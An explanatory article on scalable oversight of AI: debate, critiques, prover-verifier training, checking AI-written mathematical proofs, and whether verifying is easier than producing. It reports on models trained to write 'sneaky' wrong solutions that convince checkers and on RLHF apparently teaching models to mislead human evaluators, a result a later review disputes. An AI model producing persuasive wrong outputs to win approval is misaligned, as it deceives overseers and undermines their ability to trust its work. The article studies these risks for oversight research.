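*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) adds evidence that debate helps people more than a single adviser does. On factual claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consulting a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. The evidence on using models as judges is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, models given human profiles judged debates more accurately than people did, at 78.5 against 70.1 per cent. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved some weaker models' judgments but made no comparable difference in most settings, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

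Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Critiques and solutions written for a checker

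A written critique requires less of the reader than a debate. A model lists the faults it finds in a piece of work, and the person checks each one. If the accountant read the critique "This code compares invoice numbers, so it treats 77 and 77-A as different bills", she could see the mistake without reading the code. Bowman and colleagues see their results as further support for an earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues (2022), who studied models that critique answers to help human evaluators. A critique can also be hard to judge, for example a prediction that the program will fail under a heavy load. Khan and colleagues note that a critique of the critique can then help, which makes the process more like a debate.

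Another approach is to train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school mathematics problems and rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

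The researchers then trained a large model together with a much smaller one that acted as the checker:

1. The checker learns to predict which solutions are correct, using problems with known answers.
2. The large model writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the checker. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the checker.
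3. A new checker trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the process repeats.

Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

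The method worked when the checker had about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a checker can be too weak for the task, though they cannot rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If so, training a model to write for a weak checker would stop helping once the gap in ability became too large. School mathematics also has known answers to train on, which the hardest oversight problems lack.

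### When training rewards approval

Companies often train models on human ratings of their answers, or on ratings from a program that imitates human raters. If raters cannot tell right from wrong, this training may reward answers for seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged two small models' outputs before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

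| Before → after training | Answers, trained on ratings for this task | Answers, trained on general chat ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |
| Change in outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Each question had only two possible answers, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5 per cent was worse than chance.

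However, it is doubtful that ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and may account for much of the result. When they corrected one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The table shows that people can become worse at judging a model's work while approving more of it, but not how often this happens in practice.

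Khan and colleagues provide separate evidence that a single persuasive adviser is risky, although the judges in this test were models. The judges became less accurate when the researchers selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, but more accurate when they selected debaters' arguments the same way, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

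On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results also have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

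With a Lean proof, nobody has to follow a long argument to know that it contains no false step. This removes the hardest part of the checking, but other questions remain.

| Question | Result with a Lean proof | Result without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | The computer checks | Specialists must read the proof |
| Does the formal theorem match the manuscript's claim? | A mathematician must read the theorem and its definitions | There is no formal theorem to compare |
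| Is the result new? | Specialists must search earlier work | Specialists must search earlier work |
| Does it matter? | Specialists must judge | Specialists must judge |

The second question, whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim, is easy to overlook. Suppose a manuscript claims that every number of a certain kind is prime, but the formal definition contains a mistake and no number fits it. The formal theorem is then true because it has no exceptions, and the computer accepts the proof, but the manuscript's claim could still be false. A mathematician can catch the mistake by reading the definition, which is usually far shorter than the proof. However, Siu and colleagues found that people often misread formal statements.

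Readers have to find any mistakes themselves in the results that lack a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the collection, but that figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain, since specialists had barely begun to read.

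International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to review a major result. The model used, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings. Even if the writing looks expert, the unformalized results remain unconfirmed claims until specialists have read them.

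### Is checking easier than producing?

Many proposals for oversight rely on the assumption that people can judge an answer more easily than they can produce one. This is clearly true for some problems. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two.

Interactive proofs extend this advantage to claims that have no known short proof. In the network task that Shu and colleagues used, if the model's claim is false, even an infinitely capable model can only guess which network the checker picked, with a one in two chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in eight million. The method works even if the checker has no insight into the problem, as long as the model cannot discover the checker's random choices.

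Passing such a check can still be hard for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, completed an average of 62 of Shu and colleagues' 100 proof tasks. In eight of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, it identified the right method but failed to get its proof accepted. Finding an answer and putting it in a form that a checker accepts are partly separate skills, as the legibility tax also suggests.

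The opposing view is that open-ended work has no easy check of this kind. Nobody has a set of questions that can establish whether a research project asked something worthwhile, chose a suitable method or drew the right conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

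Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and researchers may favour their own approach to a question. But the original authors were unusually well placed to judge, because they had worked on the same questions. Someone who only checked that the code ran could have approved work that the original authors rejected. In this case, checking the research required much of the same knowledge as doing it.

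The two views fit different parts of a job. The accountant can quickly confirm a flagged duplicate from a bank statement, but finding every duplicate the system missed could take as long as doing the whole job herself. If she asked an agent to redesign how her department pays its suppliers, a machine could check that the new system never pays the same invoice number twice. People who know the department would still have to judge whether suppliers and clerks could work with it, and they might not know until they had used it for some time.
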